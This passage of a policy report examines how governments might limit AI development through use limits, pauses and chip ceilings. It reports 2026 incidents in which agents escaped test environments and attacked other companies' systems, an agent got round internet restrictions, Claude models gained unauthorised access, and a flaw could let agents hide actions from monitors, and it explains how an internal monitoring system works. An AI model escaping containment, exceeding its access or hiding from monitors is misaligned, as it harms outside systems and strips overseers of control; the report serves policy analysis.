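He estimates that the stricter measures would probably give governments at least a year, because developers would need about that long to find new training methods, if they could find them at all. Putting the measures in place might take another year, so governments would have about two years in total to develop something more robust, such as security features on the chips.

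After about a week's work, Clymer wrote that it was an open question whether anyone could build such checks quickly. In a later edit he called it feasible on short notice and expected some working prototypes within months, most likely for re-running outputs and accounting for memory. He would not rely on any of these checks if an agreement began while AI systems were rapidly inventing new training methods.

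Even a perfect version of this regime would show only which model ran. If a developer had an approved model write a million worked solutions and then trained another model on them at a different site, every output would still match and every wipe would still succeed. The regime would rule out pretraining and RL at the monitored site, but inspectors would still have to look for the synthetic data wherever training takes place.

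### When training and inference look alike

Most of these checks depend on training and inference leaving different traces, which classifiers can now tell apart. Ansari warns that the difference may fade as longer reasoning adds more capability after training and developers find better ways to adapt finished models.

Suppose a company offered a model that adjusted a small share of its parameters for each customer. A rule that treated every parameter change as training would then cover millions of users during ordinary service. If the rule ignored small changes, a developer could improve a model a little at a time without any of it counting as training. Ansari notes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

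## Limiting what the chips may be used for

Governments could regulate what chips are used for instead of deciding which calculations count as training. Such a rule might limit how much compute a developer uses for research, forbid one kind of training for a time, or let a data centre run only certain models. Developers tried some of these measures on themselves in 2026, mostly after their own agents had broken into other people's computers.

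| Limit on use | Longer reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget or share of compute for research | Covered inside the developer | Covered | Covered |
| Pause on a kind of training | Not covered | Covered if the pause includes it | Covered only if the pause includes inference |
| Rules on running models inside the developer | Covered inside the developer | Rollouts covered | Covered |
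| List of approved models | Not covered | Covered, because it makes a new model | Writing it is not covered |
| List of approved training methods | Not covered | Covered | Covered when someone trains on it |
| Restrictions on access to closed models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for text from those models |

### Budgets for research

A purpose budget limits the compute a developer may use for one activity, either to a fixed amount or to a share of its total compute. A budget for research would cover experiments, rollouts, synthetic data and the staff's use of models, whether or not these counted as training.

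Anthropic's share was at least 66% in the first half of 2026, so a 50% limit would have forced it to move about $1.4 billion of compute to its customers in those six months or leave that compute unused.

A developer can quickly outgrow a limit on the share of its chips used for research. If its capacity grew as fast as the world's, by a factor of 2.6 a year, and its research share were cut from 66% to 25%, after a year it would have about as many chips for research as before the cut, because 25% of 2.6 times the chips is 65% of the original number. A fixed budget in chip-hours avoids this problem.

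Either version depends on how the developer labels its work. An engineer who has Claude repair the billing system is doing ordinary business, but might next ask it to speed up the training code. A developer could also sell access to a friendly company that does research on its behalf, or train on text it first generated for customers. An auditor could detect this only by tracing how the output was used.

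### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company next paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed the jobs one by one before letting them resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer while it did smaller ones. The largest run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

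OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference 11 days after the pause began, on October 1, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

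During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting training without internet access. In a review earlier in the year, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

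Anthropic also paused some work after three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and tools in which a model practises. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

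In November, Anthropic postponed that month's planned start of pretraining for its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay would let the company better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts as people intend. He said no incident had prompted it (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). In its stock-market filing, Anthropic mentions a pretraining delay of more than a month, probably the same one, and warns investors that such delays can postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026).

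These pauses were meant to make training safer, and they are weak evidence that a pause can restrain capability, because the developers still had their chips. Suppose a two-week pause on RL frees 100,000 H100s, and the developer uses them to run a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 10% utilisation, the model would write about 60 trillion tokens in that time, twice as much text as Xiaomi used to pretrain MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The developer could train on the best of it as soon as the pause ended. OpenAI's September pause covered more because it included inference with tools, but a model can write training data without tools.

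A voluntary pause also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

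### When models do the research

A developer's internal use of its models matters most if the models are doing AI research. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The agents still need a lot of help. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

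Running agents takes few chips compared with training a model. A training run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a 91-billion-parameter model. An H100 at 10% utilisation can generate about 540 tokens a second with that model, enough for about 11 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. One per cent of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, or 17,000 H100-equivalents, could keep about 185,000 such agents writing continuously. The real number would be lower, perhaps much lower, because agents also read a great deal of text.

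A per-run cap doesn't count any of this compute, but the research done with it would weaken the cap. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now could match one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. If agents doubled the pace of research, methods would improve ninefold a year, and the same run could match one that takes 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP today. Agents may not speed up research that much, because experiments need chips too and people still set the priorities.

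Rules for internal use could require approval before staff use a new model, limit the number of agents, or require the developer to monitor them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

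The system looks for theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. It doesn't limit how much research the agents do, and an agent that finds a better training method would not set off an alarm. The company it monitors also controls it, so a regulator who relied on its records would be exposed to weaknesses like the one METR and Redwood found.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two bills in Congress that would give the government more information about how developers use their models internally. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from this internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that can materially speed up AI research. Neither reporting requirement would limit compute.

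### Approved models and approved research

A government could let data centres run only models on an approved list, and manufacturers might eventually build chips that enforce the list. RL changes a model's parameters, so a developer would need new approval before running the updated model. The rule would therefore stop RL and distillation at any site that obeyed it. Customers could no longer adapt a model to their own needs, and developers would have to wait for approval to release even a small improvement.

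Approving a model wouldn't stop it from writing data for a training run elsewhere. It also wouldn't limit how long the model reasons, so a regulator would have to approve a reasoning budget too.

Besides its caps and its list of approved techniques for monitored runs, the draft treaty from MIRI, by Scher and colleagues, would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A better algorithm would let a developer achieve more under the same cap, and a way to train over slow connections would undermine the cluster limit. Research doesn't always need many chips, so the draft relies on interviews with researchers and protected channels for whistleblowers to detect it.

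The ban has drawbacks. Faster inference makes chatbots cheaper for everyone, but it also makes rollouts and synthetic data cheaper, so officials would have to decide whether to allow work on faster inference. AI agents would make the ban harder to enforce. A researcher could ask an approved model to design a better training algorithm, and the data centre would pass every check that compared the running model with the approved list. An interviewer might still catch the researcher, but would have fewer colleagues to question.

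### Making closed models harder to copy

Companies can slow distillation by restricting what customers see and how much they can ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use classifiers to flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that a customer sends back. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its own testers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts before these changes and under 1% afterwards.

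Hiding a model's reasoning protects its skill in mathematics better than its skill in software engineering. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer sees each action and can check whether the code works. Developers can train a student model on those actions and then improve it with their own RL. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

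Limits on the number of requests do little against small-scale distillation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists Anthropic's published limits, which ranged from 50 requests a minute for the lowest paying tier to 4,000 for a high one. At 50 a minute, a customer would need 20 minutes to ask as many questions as Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1. At 4,000 a minute, a single account could take 31 days to send 180 million messages, the total that Anthropic attributed to five Chinese companies over five months. Limits on tokens would lengthen both times, but a distiller can open more accounts or buy access from resellers. ChinaTalk reports that some resellers also sell their users' conversations as training data. None of these limits applies to open models.

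### What the pacing proposals would limit

In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower progress but not a halt. Holland & Knight summarise his plan in three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to allow. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards. For example, a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before development continues. Third, the agreement would extend to other governments, with inspections.

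The second step could include limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. The last of these would affect inference inside the developer, which training caps do not cover. Amodei's November essay adds a proposal for a law that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Amodei also wants the law to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and to control the pace of development.

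In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. The letter doesn't ask for a pause or set a compute limit. The signatories disagree about the means, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design the tools voluntarily. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic.

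Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, would have the government define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is close to a purpose budget, although the incentives need not fix an amount of compute. The thresholds depend on information that companies mostly keep to themselves, so Fist and colleagues start with disclosure and better verification technology. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing the research outweigh the harm.

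Other plans come from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and from Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation. ChinaTalk draws on their work and treats limits on companies' compute, or on their use of AI to automate research, as the most representative form of pacing.

| Proposal | Limit on compute | Limit on other things |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Possible limit on training compute in the second step | Capability checkpoints, AI used to improve AI |
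| Amodei's proposed law | Pace controls, with no published amount | Training, internal use and release of risky models |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | None yet; it asks for the tools |
| Institute for Progress | No cap; incentives may move compute | The riskiest automated research |
| Pacing as ChinaTalk describes it | Possible limit on companies' compute | Possible limit on automated research |
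| MIRI's draft | Caps of 10^24 FLOP on training and 10^23 on post-training | Research towards superintelligence, methods that weaken verification |

Only MIRI's draft includes numbers. It leaves the use of existing models largely unrestricted, so it has to rely on its research restrictions instead of a limit on internal inference.

### What providers can already control

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference, drawn from research papers and the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Six monitor inference, for example by counting reasoning tokens. Seven verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits, for example by restricting who can use a model or switching it off.

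Ansari rates 15 of the 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, meaning that a major provider already runs the underlying technology. The rating does not mean that the mechanism would satisfy a regulator. Of the other five, Ansari rates two as needing two or three years, two as needing substantial research, and one, using the measured energy or cost of each request as a governance tool, as speculative.

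The survey also asks which mechanisms would work against opponents with different resources and roles:

| Opponent | Adequate mechanisms, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| Operator with a state's resources | 0 |

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective against a state that operates the service. The three are rate limits, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and secure enclaves that certify what code they ran. A state operator can falsify most of the records the other mechanisms depend on. Ansari also finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards that developers train into a model, although outside controls such as access restrictions may survive.

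These ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two. The finding rules out trusting a rival government's token counts, but not using network taps or inspectors, because the survey concentrates on commercial services. For open models on private machines, Ansari relies instead on controlling the hardware.

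According to Ansari, existing compute thresholds do not cover inference. However, a limit on what the chips may be used for could build on the European Commission's count of private synthetic data, because developers already have to record why they generated the text.

### Objections to limits on use

Privacy is a harder problem for limits on inference than for limits on training, because inference records can include people's conversations. A regulator could ask only for the token counts that providers already keep for billing. Those would be enough to enforce a cap on total use, but they wouldn't show whether a user was writing a novel or a training set. Content logs could help, but OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of storage. A regulator who wants to limit what the chips are used for therefore has to accept some loss of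 privacy, or check only the developer's own staff and research clusters.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to voluntary agreements in the United States. Courts treat an agreement between competitors that does nothing but restrict output as illegal regardless of its motive, and Holland & Knight think a collective promise to slow capability development could be treated this way. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and set their own development schedules, but that would not commit them to limit compute. Embedded evaluators need no agreement between competitors. For stronger measures, Amodei suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers, and Congress could also impose the limit itself.

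Limits on use would also take away useful services. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry, but they want to preserve today's uses of AI. A limit on research inside the developer leaves customers with the existing models and may free chips to serve them. But customers can do research too. If a regulator exempted all customer use, developers could move their agents to an outside company. Restricting what customers may ask would hurt many legitimate programmers.

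Rivals might also refuse to join. Meta was speeding up as OpenAI slowed in August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement with China but without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

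ChinaTalk is more optimistic about a partial slowdown. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by roughly three months. Halving compute would therefore remove less than half of the seven-month public lead, while cutting compute by three-quarters would remove nearly all of it. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models.

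ChinaTalk argues that holding back new models would give up even less of the lead, because distillers would have fewer new models to copy. But delaying a release doesn't reduce anyone's compute. The developer could keep using the new model for its own research while everyone else waited.

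## Working out what a ceiling on the number of chips allows

A chip-stock ceiling limits how many chips a developer has, so nobody has to decide which operations count as training, whereas delaying a release or pausing one kind of training leaves the developer with all its chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which developers divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and the three shares must add up to one. An hour of chip time used for rollouts is unavailable for pretraining, synthetic data or customers. Ansari argues on similar grounds that hardware controls become more important as inference gets better at replacing training.

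How much a ceiling restrains a developer depends on how much capacity remains after it has served its customers.

### An invented ceiling of 100,000 chips

Suppose a government limits a developer to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, these chips can perform

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year

which is enough for about 156 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. The model in the invented ledger took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the widest count, or about 1.3% of the year's total. It has 10^11 active parameters, so if the developer also uses it to generate 10^12 tokens a day for customers, the service takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and 7.3 × 10^25 a year.

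| Use | FLOP in a year | Chips at 50% utilisation | Chips at 25% for training, 10% for generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model in the ledger | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 3,900 |
| Serving 10^12 tokens a day | 7.3 × 10^25 | 4,700 | 23,400 |
| Both | 9.4 × 10^25 | 6,000 | 27,300 |
| Left under the ceiling | 1.5 × 10^27 | 94,000 | 72,700 |

At 50% utilisation, about 6,000 chips would be enough for both. The last column uses the lower utilisation from the ledger and is probably closer to practice. At that utilisation, if a regulator set the ceiling at 6,000 chips to protect the service, the developer could provide only about a quarter of it, even if it did no training.

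A ceiling of 100,000 chips limits this developer very little. With the 72,700 chips left over (last column), it could generate about 1,100 trillion tokens in a year, nearly 40 times as much text as Xiaomi used to pretrain MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Lowering the ceiling to 27,300 chips would remove the spare capacity but leave plenty of compute for RL and synthetic data. The teacher's writing and the rollouts in the ledger together take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the service uses in 30 days. The developer could double both by turning away one request in twelve for a year. Real services are larger. In spring 2025 Google was already processing about 16 times as many tokens a day as this service, so a ceiling that let Google keep serving its users would leave it with far more chips to divert.

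The invented ceiling wouldn't prevent a frontier training run either. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip had the capacity of an H100 and ran at 25 to 50% utilisation, the run used between 2.6 × 10^26 and 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could do a run of that size under the ceiling if it stopped running its services.

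### A ceiling limits a rate

A ceiling on the number of chips limits a developer's FLOP per year, so it allows larger training runs the longer the developer trains, unlike a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP per run. The table shows how long a run would take if the developer used all its chips for it at 25% utilisation. The last column is roughly Astra's scale.

| Chips allowed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
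|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 days | 15 months | 64 years |
| 6,000 | 8 days | 11 weeks | 11 years |
| 27,300 | 41 hours | 17 days | 2.3 years |
| 100,000 | 11 hours | 5 days | 8 months |

A chip ceiling high enough to run the hypothetical service can't replace a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because 27,300 chips could exceed that cap in two days. But a frontier-scale run would take those chips more than two years, and the developer would have to switch off the service to attempt it, which customers would notice.

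*AI Breakout Time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would base a pause on this kind of delay. Its model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited enrichment partly so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. A regulator can work backwards from the warning time it wants:

chips allowed = FLOP of the forbidden run ÷ (FLOP per chip per year × years of warning)

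A determined violator might reach 50% utilisation, or 1.56 × 10^22 FLOP per chip per year. To give a year's warning of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling would have to be 32,000 chips. To give two years' warning, it would have to be 16,000, which is fewer than the hypothetical service needs.

Gan's model shows why the number of chips matters even to an agreement that limits only training. In his main example, compute doubles every six months while neither country improves its models. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later, with 16 times as many chips, it would need less than six months. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

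The 18.9 months depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, and he presents the numbers as an illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months. If compute does not grow in his equations, the catch-up time no longer shrinks as the pause goes on. A ceiling on chips would therefore make a pause on training easier to sustain, even if the ceiling were too high to stop a large run.

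### Better methods shrink the ceiling needed

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates from 3× to 60× a year for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The table applies the lowest and highest rates to a capability that takes 100,000 chips today and shows how many chips it would take later.

| Years from now | At 3× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
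| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | Less than one |

At 3× a year, the capability would need only 16 chips, the number that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored, after about eight years. At 60× a year, this would take just over two years.

The two rates probably measure different things. The lower one comes from studies of pretraining, while 60× is an estimate of how quickly followers catch up with a capability that someone else has already demonstrated. Something nearer the lower rate seems more relevant to a ceiling meant to hold back the frontier, though the higher rate may be more relevant if the aim is to stop an existing capability from spreading.

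Neither rate has to be steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress at once. A ceiling might also slow progress, since researchers need chips for experiments, though not many compared with a frontier run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a violator could develop better methods on a small secret cluster and use them for larger training runs on its declared chips.

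To keep the ceiling effective, a regulator would have to lower it regularly. This needn't reduce today's services, because the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling too. But customers would lose the chance to use better models or more of them. Every year, owners would also have to give up chips they had paid for, based on a disputed estimate.

### Utilisation and the choice of unit

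The same 100,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year at 5% utilisation and ten times that at 50%. A ceiling gives their owner a strong reason to raise utilisation, because the owner can't buy more chips.

Manufacturers are already helping to do this for inference. Reading a prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, unlike generating the answer, so companies have started to use different hardware for the two jobs, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*. In July 2026, for example, AMD and Cerebras announced a system that uses AMD's chips to read prompts and Cerebras's to generate answers. They claim it produces five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras's hardware alone.

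A ceiling in FLOP/s also undercounts chips that have fast memory but little arithmetic capacity. Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents but generates text 20% faster than an H100. Under a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer could hold about 670,000 H20s and generate text as fast as 800,000 H100s. Pretraining would still be slow, so this undercount matters most for rollouts, synthetic data and long reasoning.

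American export controls had the same weakness. They were based on a chip's processing performance and performance density because officials believed that pretraining was the main driver of progress, according to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*. In 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, on top of the roughly one million that IFP thought were already in China. Those 1.3 million chips are equivalent to about 195,000 H100s in peak FLOP/s, but almost 1.6 million in generation speed.

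IFP proposed that the government add memory bandwidth to the measures it uses to control chips, or restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that is already controlled. Soon afterwards the government told Nvidia that exporting its H20 chips would break a rule on supercomputers. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of H20s, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), and the government reversed its ban that summer. In January 2026 it approved sales of the more powerful H200, but Beijing restricted Chinese companies from buying it. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had stopped making chips for China by March.

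A ceiling could avoid the H20 problem by comparing each chip with an H100 on arithmetic speed and on memory speed, and counting it at the higher ratio. An H20 would then count as about 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15. The regulator would have to keep revising this rule. Groq's chips, for example, keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself, so a measure based only on separate memory would miss them.

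### Rented and missing chips

A ceiling on the chips a company owns would do little, because companies can rent. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. A company ceiling would have to count the chips a company uses, and a national ceiling would have to count the chips inside the country and those its companies rent abroad.

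MIRI's draft would let people in countries outside the treaty rent chips in member countries, on the grounds that inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. Members could ban such rentals if the monitoring proved insufficient. Allowing rentals works for a cap on training, but a ceiling on the number of chips would also need a record of each customer's use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers checks that governments could introduce in about a year. Some establish whether chips are still where they should be, and others whether buyers and renters are legitimate or are using the chips for a prohibited purpose.

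Uncounted chips are a harder problem. Epoch AI tentatively puts the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error in the count would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the hypothetical ceiling. Barnett notes that most of the world's capacity is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which are easy to find. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, governments might stockpile chips before an agreement begins, and armies may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Each country would also have to convince its rivals that it had hidden nothing.

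A company can hold many more chips than the rules allow. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in violation of American rules. IFP estimated in 2025 that Huawei's stocks might be enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips, each with around 60% of an H100's speed at inference.

Fithian is more optimistic about a census. He points out that AI chips are expensive equipment with long paper trails, and that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. A census based on such records would find most commercial chips, but not chips that a state was hiding, which would worry its rivals most.

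The draft treaty would give its members 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop owners from falsely reporting chips as broken and keeping them.

### Who would limit production

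Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty would let the treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues want the limit to allow enough chips for replacing old ones and for modest growth in approved uses, without letting any country build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty. The draft doesn't suggest a number for the annual limit, and it sets no ceiling on the total number of chips.

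Article VI would also stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. The rules on chipmaking equipment are stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. The council would have to agree unanimously to each transfer of equipment, even between members. If monitoring failed altogether, Scher and colleagues suggest a ban on all new AI chips, though the world would lose the useful work those chips could have done.

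A limit on chip production takes years to become a limit on the stock of chips. If chips last five years and factories make 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, the stock eventually settles at 100,000. Until then, existing chips matter much more than new ones. World capacity has been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, so more than 60% of it is less than a year old. If all production stopped now, most of that capacity would still be working in four years.

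More than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter version in October 2026, in a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". They would stop production for about ten years of all chips capable of training frontier models and phase out existing ones, but would allow international research sites where scientists could use such chips for declared work. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion piece by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint ran in English, summarises the case for the plan.

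Under the plan, factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. A few such chips already exist. The plan sets no ceiling on their number, so it would limit training on synthetic data but not generating that data.

Much of Eichengreen and colleagues' case depends on how large a serious violation would have to be. They accept that nobody may be able to detect someone training a small model on one computer. But to go well beyond Astra, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that it was doing something else. They add that a pause might not last without a good census of existing chips, and that the companies with the best models could become privileged monopolists.

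The scale argument gets weaker over time, as they acknowledge. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they would be about 59,000 times better in ten years, and a run that takes 100,000 chips today would need two chips. The pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers would have fewer chips to experiment with, but the plan would work for a decade only if the pause slowed progress a great deal.

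Production is the easiest part to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, that three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. One of those machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. The main exception to this concentration is China's supply chain, which Scher and colleagues say already produces some notable AI chips.

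### Whether a ceiling is too blunt

The main objection to a ceiling is that it limits a hospital's chatbot as well as a secret training run. In the invented case, serving customers takes six times as many chips as building the model, so lowering the ceiling would hurt customers long before it restrained the developer. The developer also chooses what to cut. Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for research, training and its own staff in the first half of 2026. If it lost half its chips, it could keep three-quarters of that work by dropping every customer. A company that depends on revenue wouldn't do this, but a state laboratory might.

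A government could protect services by combining the ceiling with a purpose budget. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes an alternative that needs no ceiling, requiring companies to use all their compute for inference during a temporary pause. Customers would get more capacity instead of less. But inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, and companies could later train on the text generated for customers unless the rule forbade it.

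Supporters of a ceiling reply that chips are easier to count than workloads are to classify. An inspector can check a serial number without seeing code or customers' conversations. Rollouts and chatbot answers both run on the chips that the ceiling limits, so the inspector doesn't need to tell them apart.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that limits on AI development are not as hard to verify as is often claimed. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs. This would need no new technology, so inspections could start as soon as politicians agreed. Inspectors could learn what a developer intended, which counting chips would not reveal, but they could visit only the laboratories they knew about.

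A census has the same weakness, so a ceiling is easiest to verify for chips that haven't left the factory yet. If world capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, a register of new chips would cover about 62% of world capacity after one year and 85% after two. Scher and colleagues caution against being reassured by such percentages, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. After two years, up to 20 million H100-equivalents could still be missing from the register, which is 200 times the hypothetical ceiling.
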